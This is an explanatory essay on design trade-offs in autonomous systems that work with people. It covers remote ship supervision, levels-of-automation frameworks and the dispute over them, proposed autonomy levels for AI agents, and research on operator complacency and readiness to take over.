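# Making design trade-offs explicit in autonomous systems that work with people

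## What is traded when a machine is designed to work with people

An autonomous system is a machine, often a vehicle or a piece of software, that can choose and carry out actions itself within limits set by its designers or users. Few such systems work alone. People give them goals, watch them, correct them and take over from them, so designing one also means designing the work these people do. The designer has to balance how much the machine does without help, how reliable it is, how much control people keep, how fast people and machine act together, and how hard the people have to work. Improving one of these can make another worse.

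In shipping, for example, an operator at a remote operations centre on shore can supervise several cargo ships with nobody aboard. Each ship follows its route and avoids other traffic by itself, and the operator steps in when something goes wrong. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes a trial in which one centre supervised three vessels at once for the first time. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has written rules for such ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), they took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code for cargo ships, and a binding version should enter into force in 2032. The code, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, excludes warships. Many of its definitions are worth borrowing because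 shipbuilders and inspectors have to be able to apply them.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a machine carrying out a function that a person would otherwise perform, such as an autopilot holding a ship's heading. Autonomy is a system's capacity to choose and carry out actions itself within set limits. A navigation system that detects a crossing ferry and chooses between slowing down and turning has some autonomy. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* notes that the word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". This origin has probably encouraged people to expect more of autonomy than engineers usually mean by it.

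Researchers disagree about what makes an autonomous machine different from other machines. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue that all machines are deterministic and algorithmic, so the difference lies in how people see them. A fighter pilot sets an autopilot with no more thought than someone choosing a floor in a lift, yet would recoil from a dangerous mission on which an autonomous drone had replaced a trusted wingman. Both machines use sophisticated decision-making to keep the pilot alive, but the pilot can easily check what the autopilot does and has to believe that the drone will help when it matters. They also cite an experiment with a planner that re-routed a drone. When participants saw the planner's reasons, they complied twice as often, and how much they trusted it no longer predicted whether they complied.

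But Lyons and colleagues also list properties that mark a machine as autonomous, including learning, adapting to situations it wasn't designed for, and having some authority to direct its own actions. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because if these properties determine whether a machine is autonomous, an observer can be wrong about it.

Other researchers locate the difference between automation and autonomy in the machine itself. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) treat autonomy as a higher level of automation that is self-determined, whereas ordinary automation depends on external control. In *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, Midwood (2026) writes that automation may execute predetermined functions, while autonomy selects among courses of action under uncertainty.

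*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* argues that definitions of autonomy based on learning or perception are hard to use when approving a ship, because somebody must first define those terms well enough to test for them. It proposes simpler definitions. Equipment is automatic if it *can* run without human intervention under specified conditions, though a person may still need to pay attention to it. It is autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to run without human assistance under certain conditions. IMO uses nearly the same wording. Under this definition, calling a system autonomous means that somebody has tested it and vouches that nobody needs to help it within those conditions.

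That definition is the most useful of these for design, because a designer can grant or withhold autonomy one function at a time and specify the conditions under which it holds. The idea that autonomy is in the eye of the beholder still holds as a point about psychology, because how operators see the machine will affect when they step in, regardless of what the machine is certified to do.

Some definitions go further and make the absence of human control part of what "autonomous" means. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes a French definition, under which an autonomous weapon has "absolutely no link" with the military chain of command, and objects that a system can operate independently and still be under human control. The objection matters here because if autonomy meant lack of human control, the two would conflict by definition, and no experiment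 could test whether they do.

### Teams and tools

A human-autonomy team consists of people and one or more autonomous systems that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Research on human teams asks for rather more than that. Lyons and colleagues start from a definition in which members share at least one goal, interact socially, depend on each other's tasks and keep up distinct roles inside a larger organisation. Carrying this over to machines, they arrive at five requirements:

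- the machine has agency, meaning both the capability and the authority to act;
- it communicates;
- its communication lets people understand what it is about to do;
- people and machine share a working picture of the task, of each other's strengths and of who does what;
- each depends on the other.

The shore operator and the ships meet some of these conditions, because they depend on each other and the ships can act. But a ship that only raises alarms gives the operator little information, and almost none about its intentions.

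Gaps like this one raise doubts about the word "team". Midwood writes that "capability alone does not make a teammate", and that a team also needs members who can predict and direct one another, explicit roles, ways to delegate, and training. Workers are divided over the word too. Lyons and colleagues report that, when asked about technologies they considered intelligent, about a third of workers called the technology a teammate. Lyons and colleagues also cite an older objection that automation has no intentions, so anyone who credits it with goodwill is really crediting its designer.

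An experiment in the same review illustrates this doubt. Crews of three (a pilot, a navigator and a sensor operator) flew a simulated drone, and in some crews a software agent filled one of the seats. The crews with an agent did as well as crews of human novices but worse than crews that included an expert. Members of good human teams tell each other things before anyone asks, but the crews with an agent volunteered less information. The thin definition at the start of this part is enough for discussing design, and it does not imply that the machine is a colleague.

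### Who does what, and who answers for it

Function allocation is the design decision about which member of the team, human or machine, performs which function. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, begins with the questions of whether complete automation is mandatory, for safety reasons for example, and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either is no, designers have to divide the work between people and machines.

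The practice goes back to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better. For example, people are better at improvising and exercising judgement, while machines are better at responding quickly and repeating routine tasks. The list is dated because machines now do things that people did not expect of them in 1951, and *Function Allocation* adds that designers need more than descriptions of roles.

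Fitts's list, which compares people and machines function by function, also leaves out how dividing the work affects the person. A designer following the list would give the hours of lookout to the machine and the unusual situations to the shore operator. Each assignment looks right by itself, but together they mean that an operator who has been watching screens without touching anything must deal, in seconds, with the hardest event of the week. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) also stresses function allocation for highly autonomous defence vessels, since many of them still depend on a crew aboard or on control from elsewhere.

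Authority means being assigned to carry out a function, and responsibility means being answerable for its outcome. A system can have authority without responsibility. For example, a ship's navigation system may have the authority to turn away from a collision, but it cannot be answerable for the outcome. IMO therefore asks that exactly one human master, whether aboard or ashore, be responsible for a ship at any time and in every mode of operation, and that the master have the means to intervene. Midwood sets similar limits for a future fighter aircraft. A computer model of the pilot's physical state may issue alerts but by default commands nothing, the flight-management system may command only within bounds that people authorised beforehand, and the pilot can override.

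Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function correctly under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the probability, because a ship's good record in open sea is little evidence of how it will perform in a crowded strait. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has the owner describe each ship's capabilities and limits, called its "operational envelope". It asks that a ship leaving this envelope enter a fallback state the designers defined in advance.

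Human control is a person's ability to direct, stop or override the system in time to affect the outcome. The IMO wants the override to be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. An override button can meet all three criteria and still give the operator no control if they understand the situation only after the ship has turned.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who notices a new symbol on the chart has only grasped what is happening. The operator must also work out that the symbol represents a fishing boat with its nets out, and predict where both vessels will be in three minutes.

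Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's attention and time. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a "six-ships concept", in which one operator looks after up to six vessels in quiet open water and spends about ten minutes each hour inspecting each one. With six vessels, inspections fill the whole hour and leave no time to deal with an alarm. According to the review, it is hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship with present interfaces. Midwood points out that people with too little to do can become less engaged, so cutting workload as far as possible is not a solution either.

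### True trade-offs and poor designs

In a true trade-off, no available design can achieve more of one aim without giving up some of another. Many apparent trade-offs are only poor designs, for which some alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Engineers call such designs dominated, and the designs that no alternative dominates make up the Pareto frontier. Designers should replace a dominated design rather than agonise over it.

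*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 32 participants, some ship's navigators and some video gamers, supervised simulated vessels. The researchers varied the number of vessels (one or three), the time available to act (20 or 60 seconds), the length of passive watching beforehand (5 or 30 minutes), and whether the participant had a decision support system. Each participant intervened twice, once when the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, and once when the participant had to spot the event unaided. Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time to act, and without decision support. The longer watch affected boredom but made little difference to performance, and neither navigators nor gamers performed better than the other group.

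Giving one person three ships is a trade-off, because the company needs fewer operators but each one handles emergencies less well. The missing decision support looks more like a poor design, because supplying it improved performance and the study reports no loss in exchange, though it costs money and a different experiment might find that operators rely on it too much. The time to act is harder to classify. Sixty seconds is better for the operator than twenty, but to provide the extra forty, the ship would have to sail more slowly or raise the alarm earlier, when it is less certain that the danger is real, and earlier alarms would mean more false ones for the operator.

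A trade-off can also seem unavoidable because nobody has thought of an alternative. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes that software suggest a single cautious manoeuvre, with a brief reason, between the alert and the operator's response. This is meant to give the operator more time, and the operator can override it at once. If it works, the apparent conflict between prompt action and human control was partly due to a gap in the design. However, the evaluation used a single vessel, so the benefit to someone supervising several is untested.

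### Choices that nobody wrote down

A trade-off is explicit when the designers record the alternatives, what each gains and loses, and why they chose one. If they keep no such record, the trade-off is implicit, and often they do not notice that they are making a choice.

Suppose a ship's software announces each collision-avoidance turn and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within 20 seconds. The time limit is a single number in the program. An engineer may have calculated it from the range of the sensors, or kept it from a demonstration with a single ship. Choosing it was also a decision about human control, but nobody involved thought of it that way.

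One ship may announce a turn while the operator is halfway through inspecting another. The operator has to notice the announcement, switch screens, identify the other vessel in the encounter, judge whether the turn is safe and check that it does not create a new problem with anyone else. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover Preliminary Results* reports that some studies put the time for a safe takeover at around 20 seconds or more, and that those studies assume a person who is already in the control room. The time allowed for a veto may well run out before the operator can judge the turn. The design documents still show a human veto, but in practice the operator will probably learn either to let every turn through or to veto by reflex. After a collision, the master will be answerable for a time limit that an engineer set years before.

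The explicit version can be short. It could record that the designers considered warning windows of 20, 60 and 120 seconds, and that a longer window gives earlier but less certain warnings. It could add that 20 seconds is too short for anyone watching more than one ship, so the designers chose 60 seconds and a limit of two ships per operator. Operators, the buyer or an inspector who disagreed could then dispute the stated reasons.

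IMO's rules make design trade-offs only partly explicit. IMO asks that operators get "ample time" to establish situation awareness and take control, but it gives no figure, so the designer chooses the number and may leave it unstated. IMO also asks for a summary of who performs which task, to accompany the ship's safety certificate. In one of its examples, a control centre is approved to operate one ship and the owner adds a second, so the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. They can do so only if someone recorded the one-ship assumption when the centre was first approved.

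## Whether more autonomy means less human control

Designers often treat autonomy and human control as opposite ends of a scale, so that a machine can gain autonomy only if people lose control. This habit comes largely from a list that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that they never meant the list to guide design.

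### One scale from manual to automatic

Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation, which are steps on a scale from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, summarises them roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
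4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, and must then inform the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The ship whose operator has 20 seconds to veto each turn is at level 6.

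Sheridan and Verplank's scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 1 to 4 concern who comes up with the options, levels 5 and 6 concern whether the computer needs the person's approval or acts unless the person vetoes it, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the person is told. The scale puts all of these in one order, so at each higher level the computer takes over something that the person gives up. No level describes a machine that does more while the person also controls more. A designer who thinks only in levels will therefore conclude that more autonomy always means less control, but this follows from how the scale is ordered rather than from experiments.

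Some familiar software fits the list badly. A word processor that corrects spelling as someone types is at level 7 because it acts first and shows the result afterwards, but the writer can undo any correction with one keystroke. The ship's operator, one level lower, may not have time to judge the turn before it happens. The writer therefore has more control over the outcome than the operator.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single scale with four, for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, each ranging from fully manual to fully automatic. They wanted designers to choose the level of automation for each stage by its consequences for people, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

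On a ship, radar and cameras might find other vessels without human help and software might predict their courses, while the operator still chooses and orders each manoeuvre. The first two stages are highly automated and the last two barely are. The operator may well control this ship better than someone who has to search the radar picture unaided, so automation at one stage can support human control at another. Within each stage, however, the scale still runs from person to machine. Shneiderman complains that the model still implies full automation is the goal. That seems harsh, since the model asks designers to judge each setting by its effect on people, but he is right that it keeps that scale and only divides it into stages.

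### Two dimensions instead of one

Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues that automation and human control are separate properties, because a design can combine any amount of one with any amount of the other. He gives each its own axis. He says designers have believed they must pick a point on a single line between the two, and that his own textbook is among those that taught them this.

One of Shneiderman's examples is a device that gives pain relief to hospital patients. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little patient control. Using sensors and software to vary the dose adds automation, but the patient still has no say. Adding a trigger that the patient squeezes to the simple drip instead gives the patient more control with little automation. To prevent overdoses, that version needs a lock, which typically lasts 6 to 10 minutes after each dose, and a cap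 on the total dose over one to four hours. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger but uses software to calculate suitable doses from data about the patient and the disease. It also explains the limits to the patient, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of the devices.

He concludes from such cases that autonomy and human control can both be high, and that designers should usually aim for this when a task is complex, poorly understood and done in varying conditions. He allows exceptions for devices that have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, and for activities, such as playing the piano, that are worth doing because a person does them.

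Finally, he claims that too much automation and too much human control are both dangerous. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor. The software's designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual override. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple lock would prevent. For example, airline pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground, and few pilots would want to be able to engage it in the air.

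The argument succeeds as a proof that high automation and high control can coexist, since one working example is enough for that, but it doesn't show how often they can. Shneiderman says that researchers still need to develop objective measures of both, so the position of any device on his chart is his own judgement. Adding a second axis also doesn't rule out a trade-off. The best available designs may still form a Pareto frontier, along which more automation requires giving up some control. But with two axes, researchers can investigate whether this is true for each system, whereas the ten-level scale is built on the assumption that it is.

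The chart also combines several people's control on a single axis. In the pain-relief example, the lock is designed to take some control away from the patient, and the control centre gives some to the staff. Calling the result "high human control" involves a choice about whose control counts, which the chart doesn't show.

### A camera, an airbag and a veto that comes too late

On a phone camera, automation and human control mostly don't conflict. The software sets the focus and aperture, compensates for shaking hands and adjusts for difficult light. The user decides what to photograph and when, sees a preview, and can touch the screen to move the focus if the software has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it. Automation even adds to the user's control here, because more pictures come out as the user intended. But the camera is an easy case, because it does nothing until the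 user acts and a bad picture does little harm. Shneiderman also notes that it is *knowledgeable* users who correct the focus, so someone who has never learned how has less control over the same phone.

An airbag has to inflate before the driver could realize that a crash has begun, so it would be useless if it needed the driver's approval. For the driver at that moment, more automation does mean less control. People control the airbag at other times, when engineers decide what should trigger it and test it, and later when they study how it has performed on the road and improve it. Shneiderman accepts full computer control under these conditions. This is reasonable because a crash is a fairly narrow kind of event, and people broadly agree beforehand on what the airbag should do.

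Shneiderman puts defensive weapons in the same group as airbags, which is harder to accept. A missile battery may also have to fire before a person can check the target, but engineers cannot determine in advance which approaching aircraft will be hostile. His own list of disasters from excessive autonomy includes the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War. If the veto period is too short for a person to make a judgment, as it may be on the ship, a system nominally at level 6 is effectively at level 7. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, requires that people keep ultimate authority over AI systems, even those that act as collaborators, but this requirement does not give them more time to decide.

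People who can reverse a machine's action still have some control over its outcome, even if the machine acted too fast for them to prevent it. Trading programs have caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, but Shneiderman points out that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage. Autonomy and human control are hardest to reconcile when the machine acts faster than people can judge, nobody can undo the result, and situations vary too much for people to decide in advance what should happen.

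### Setting the rules without steering

People can also control a system by setting rules and letting it act within them. Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021), in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, examined this arrangement for drones over cities. A conventional air traffic controller can handle only about 7 to 15 aircraft at once. Drones over a city would cross the screen much faster and come into conflict more often, so the researchers designed a system in which controllers cannot steer individual drones. Controllers instead draw no-fly zones, which can exempt certain operators, and assign groups of drones to different altitudes. The drones plan their own routes within these rules and avoid one another.

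The researchers developed the design in two workshops, with four and five participants, most of whom had worked in air traffic control, and tried it in a simulator. In the episode they analysed most closely, two delivery companies plan routes that cross. Before any drone takes off, the controller runs the planned traffic forward at high speed to see where conflicts will occur. She puts a zone over each company's hub that keeps other companies' drones out. She runs the traffic again and finds that conflicts remain between the hubs, so she moves one company to a different altitude and checks again. The episode took 3 minutes and 23 seconds.

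To say what the controller has gained and lost, Lundberg and colleagues distinguish six levels of control:

- deciding what kind of situation this is;
- setting goals;
- weighing the goals against each other;
- choosing general plans;
- fitting the plans to the circumstances;
- steering.

The controllers work mainly on the plans and how well they fit the situation. They no longer steer the drones, and laws and regulations limit what they can decide about goals. The researchers argue that this arrangement can still increase people's autonomy, because controllers who steered every drone would have no time to plan or rethink the situation.

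That argument is convincing against requiring controllers to steer every drone, but much weaker against letting them take over one. A controller who sees a drone heading somewhere it should not go can draw a zone around the danger, but cannot turn the drone directly. The design gives her control over the traffic as a whole but takes away her control over each aircraft. That loss is small if nobody could have steered hundreds of drones anyway, but large if one particular drone matters.

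Controllers can also use only the tools that the designers thought of. In one workshop, participants discussed an ambulance helicopter that might land away from the hospital. Reserving a corridor through the traffic could be the obvious response, but the controller cannot order one if the designers built the system around free flight and zones. The participants also asked whether a person would have time to react to the helicopter, and concluded that otherwise the task would have to go to the machine or to someone else. In the first workshop, participants spoke of "The Computer in Brussels", a central system whose instructions they would simply follow. People can gradually come to work this way while officially remaining in charge of the rules.

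This argument is based on a design, not a measured result. Lundberg and colleagues did not compare their controllers with others who could steer, and they have not tested the system in the field. Their study does show that asking whether people have more or less control is too coarse. Designers have to ask which decisions a person controls, and when.

### The dispute over levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Department of Defense, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy. It reports that the task force reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them of little help to designers.

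One objection was that levels of autonomy direct attention to the computer, when what matters is how the computer and its operator work together. Another was that they imply a vehicle runs at one level for a whole mission. In fact, a vehicle performs many functions at once, and the division of work between person and computer can differ between functions and change from minute to minute. No single level describes a drone that follows its route automatically while a person points the camera and an analyst on the ground interprets the pictures.

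The task force also thought that levels made poor plans for development. If a programme treats the next level as its next milestone, its engineers build the functions that level seems to require. They may neglect the displays and tools operators need to check what the machine is doing, and the armed forces then have to add staff to fill the gaps. The task force called the resulting designs brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply outside the conditions they were designed for. It blamed a misreading of Sheridan, whose levels were a way to describe how a person and a machine are sharing the work at a given moment. It also thought talk of levels fed commanders' fears of machines beyond anyone's control, although people supervise every such system to some degree.

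The Defense Science Board proposed that, instead of using levels of autonomy, designers examine how the division of work varies with rank and mission phase, and how it affects five trade-offs across the whole system. It wanted them to do this openly because designers had often made these decisions implicitly. The board based its case on its task force's reading and observation of military programmes, and does not report experiments of its own. Its second objection to levels is the most persuasive, but it applies mainly to giving a whole vehicle one number. Designers can still rate each function separately, as NASA engineers have done with an eight-level scale.

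Researchers took up the dispute again a few years later in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The special issue opened with a paper by the engineer David Kaber, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning summarize his position and reply to it in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Kaber accepts that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results, but he would keep levels because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. He wants to make them more fine-grained. He also cites the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering society, has adopted.

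Others also defended levels of automation. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, wrote in the same journal that the level of automation is a key aspect of designing for autonomy. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) agrees with Kaber but calls for richer models and more studies in the field.

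Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that finer levels would predict any better. They re-examined the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues reviewed in 2014 and found that only four had used participants other than students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators to these four. For each of the five, they gave a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. For performance on the main task in routine conditions, the values were −0.816, 0, 0, 1 and 0, from which a designer could not predict much. In their own experiment, situation awareness rose with automation, which counts against the assumption that automation must reduce people's grasp of events.

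These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The method counts a difference as real only if it is statistically significant, so a zero may mean only that the experiment was too small. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the method, and had not yet published their own experiment. The data give a designer no grounds for using a table of levels to predict how the degree of automation will affect skilled operators, but they do not show that it has no effect.

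Experience in industry supports the same conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written strict levels of automation into their policies. Several dropped the levels because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other systems on and off independently, and the combinations do not fall on a single scale from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on levels of automation asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes. The SAE levels for cars leave out automatic emergency braking, although it also controls the car's motion.

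Jamieson and Skraaning also reject the argument that researchers should keep levels until there is something better, since waiting for a replacement can stop people from looking for one. In their work on nuclear plants, they found no useful guidance in research on levels for questions such as whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or a single one that speaks for all of them, and whether one member of the crew or everyone should talk to it. Levels are a poor basis for predicting whether an operator will be able to keep control, though Kaber has a point that people in a design meeting need words for who does what, and levels supply some.

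### Levels for AI agents

The same question has come up again with AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out actions such as searching the web, sending email or running code. These programs now usually run on language models. Since 2025, several researchers have proposed levels of autonomy for them. At least two of these proposals separate an agent's autonomy from its capability, but even in these, people have less control as autonomy increases.

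In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe five levels of autonomy, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. They specify who is in control at each level, from the human at the lowest to the system at the highest. They write that "the more autonomous the system, the more we cede human control", and argue from this that nobody should build the highest level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, likewise define full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control. Under such definitions, more autonomy means less human control regardless of how a system is designed.

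Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, come closer to treating autonomy as a matter of design. They argue that developers can choose it separately from capability, since a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Their five levels describe the user's role:

- An **operator** directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
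- A **collaborator** shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A **consultant** can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over.
- An **approver** deals with obstacles and signs off consequential actions.
- An **observer** can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without user involvement, so the user's means of control shrink from one role to the next. But a user can be involved without having much control. Feng and colleagues worry, for example, that approvers will lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes.

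*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the six levels of autonomy for cars to AI agents, and moving from level 2 to level 3 on this scale can increase human control. An agent at level 3 can decide when to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied at level 2, because they could send email and run commands but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. An agent that learned to recognise this would move up a level, and its owner would probably gain control because the agent would ask for help when it needed it. At level 5, the agent has full autonomy in all conditions, and more autonomy again means less human control.

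*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) rates what an agent can do and what it may do on separate scales. Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets a ceiling on its permission level. They then lower that level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the developers must redesign the application. This separation is useful, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on tests of capability. Higher permission levels again shift control from people to agents, and Zheng and colleagues expect actions at those levels to be harder for people to reverse.

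They do treat reversibility as a separate condition at the middle level, where an agent may act without approval if people can undo what it does or limit the harm. Their example is a coding agent that saves its changes to a repository which keeps every earlier version. It could work all night with nobody involved, and its user could still discard the changes in the morning. A scale of user involvement would give the same level to an agent that sent commands to a chemical plant all night, even though the effects of those commands might be irreversible by morning.

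## Reliability and people's readiness to take over

When a machine's mistake can't be undone, either the machine must not make it or a person must catch it in time. Human-factors researchers have argued for more than forty years that these two safeguards are not independent, because people catch a smaller share of mistakes when the machine rarely makes any. If they are right, making the machine more reliable can make the team as a whole less safe, and designers can easily miss this if they treat the safeguards as independent.

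### How a supervisor loses readiness

In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) observes that designers may see operators as unreliable and try to get rid of them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate. Operators usually have to watch the automatic controls and take over when these go wrong. Both tasks are hard, and automation removes much of what used to make operators good at them.

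The first thing operators lose under automation is practice. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automatic controls may have become a beginner again. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. If this happens after a takeover, the out-of-practice operator will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or their own adjustments were wrong. They also take over when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal running. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills from years of manual control, which later generations would never acquire.

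People's attention also fades. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. To keep operators attentive, some managers made them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Someone who has not been controlling the plant also has poorer situation awareness. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once, such as the shore operator who gets 20 seconds to veto a ship's turn, has no time for this and must decide with very little information.

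Finally, the takeover may come late. Automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, if a tank leaks slowly and the controller keeps topping it up, the level looks normal until the pump can no longer keep up. By the time the operator takes over, the plant is already out of control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also pointed out that the operator often cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, since it was installed because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can.

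Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. She thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate for a failure that develops within seconds, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

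Her case rests on earlier findings and on reasoning from them. She does not measure how much worse takeovers become.

Mica Endsley gave the argument a more general form, which she called the automation conundrum, in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). It holds that adding autonomy to a system, and making it more reliable and robust, lowers the operators' situation awareness and makes them less likely to be able to take over. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists complacency, excessive trust and boredom among the causes, and says that all of them get worse as the automation improves. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) adds two more causes. Automation changes the feedback people get from the system, and passively watching a task engages them less than doing it. As a result, people are slow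 to notice a problem and then slow to work out what the system is doing.

Endsley's slides include figures that show how quickly drivers can lose practice at taking over. In 2015, Google's self-driving test cars in California averaged 1,244 miles between disengagements, in which the automatic driving stops and the test driver takes over. By 2017, the average was 5,596 miles. Someone who drove 11,000 miles a year in such a car would have gone from about nine takeovers a year to two. These figures are old, and test drivers are not ordinary motorists, but two takeovers a year is very little practice at something that has to be done well at short notice.

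The conundrum combines a claim about how much the machine does with a claim about how reliably it does it. A machine's reliability can vary independently of how much it does, so experiments on one claim do not settle the other.

### When people stop checking

Over-reliance means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. It includes complacency, in which people check the machine too little, and automation bias, in which they follow its advice even when it is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats the two as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central part.

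Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. They varied how reliable an automated system was and tested whether people noticed its failures. When watching the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. Their performance suffered when they had other work to do at the same time. This suggests that people stop watching a machine that seems to be working because something else needs their attention more, which is often a sensible choice.

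In other experiments of this kind, people noticed more of the machine's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. In an experiment with 12 participants, people monitored poorly when reliability stayed at 87.5%, but not when it alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. So people can become complacent about a machine that gets one case in eight wrong, if its error rate is steady. Such a machine is far less reliable than anything an engineer would put in charge of a ship, and it would be risky to extrapolate from it to one that fails once a year.

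Experience does not seem to solve this problem. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) used a highly reliable system and concluded that complex tasks and long experience may severely impair people's ability to notice unexpected states. Long experience with a machine that works teaches people that checking it is a waste of time.

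Bainbridge considered solving this by deliberately making the machine fail more often, but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the machine. Too little reliance is also a problem. She cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

### What 18 experiments found

The best-known evidence on the effects of how much a machine does, as opposed to how reliably it does it, is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more at one stage of a task or takes on later stages, such as choosing an action.

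Few of the experiments had reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and then ranked them again by how well people did. Conditions that did not differ significantly got tied ranks. They calculated the rank correlation between the two orders for each experiment and averaged the results:

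| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation went with better performance in routine work, but worse performance once people had to do the task by hand again. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Situation awareness also fell with more automation. The result for workload was the least certain. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the experiments disagreed. With more automation, workload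 fell strongly in six of them, showed no relation in four and rose strongly in two.

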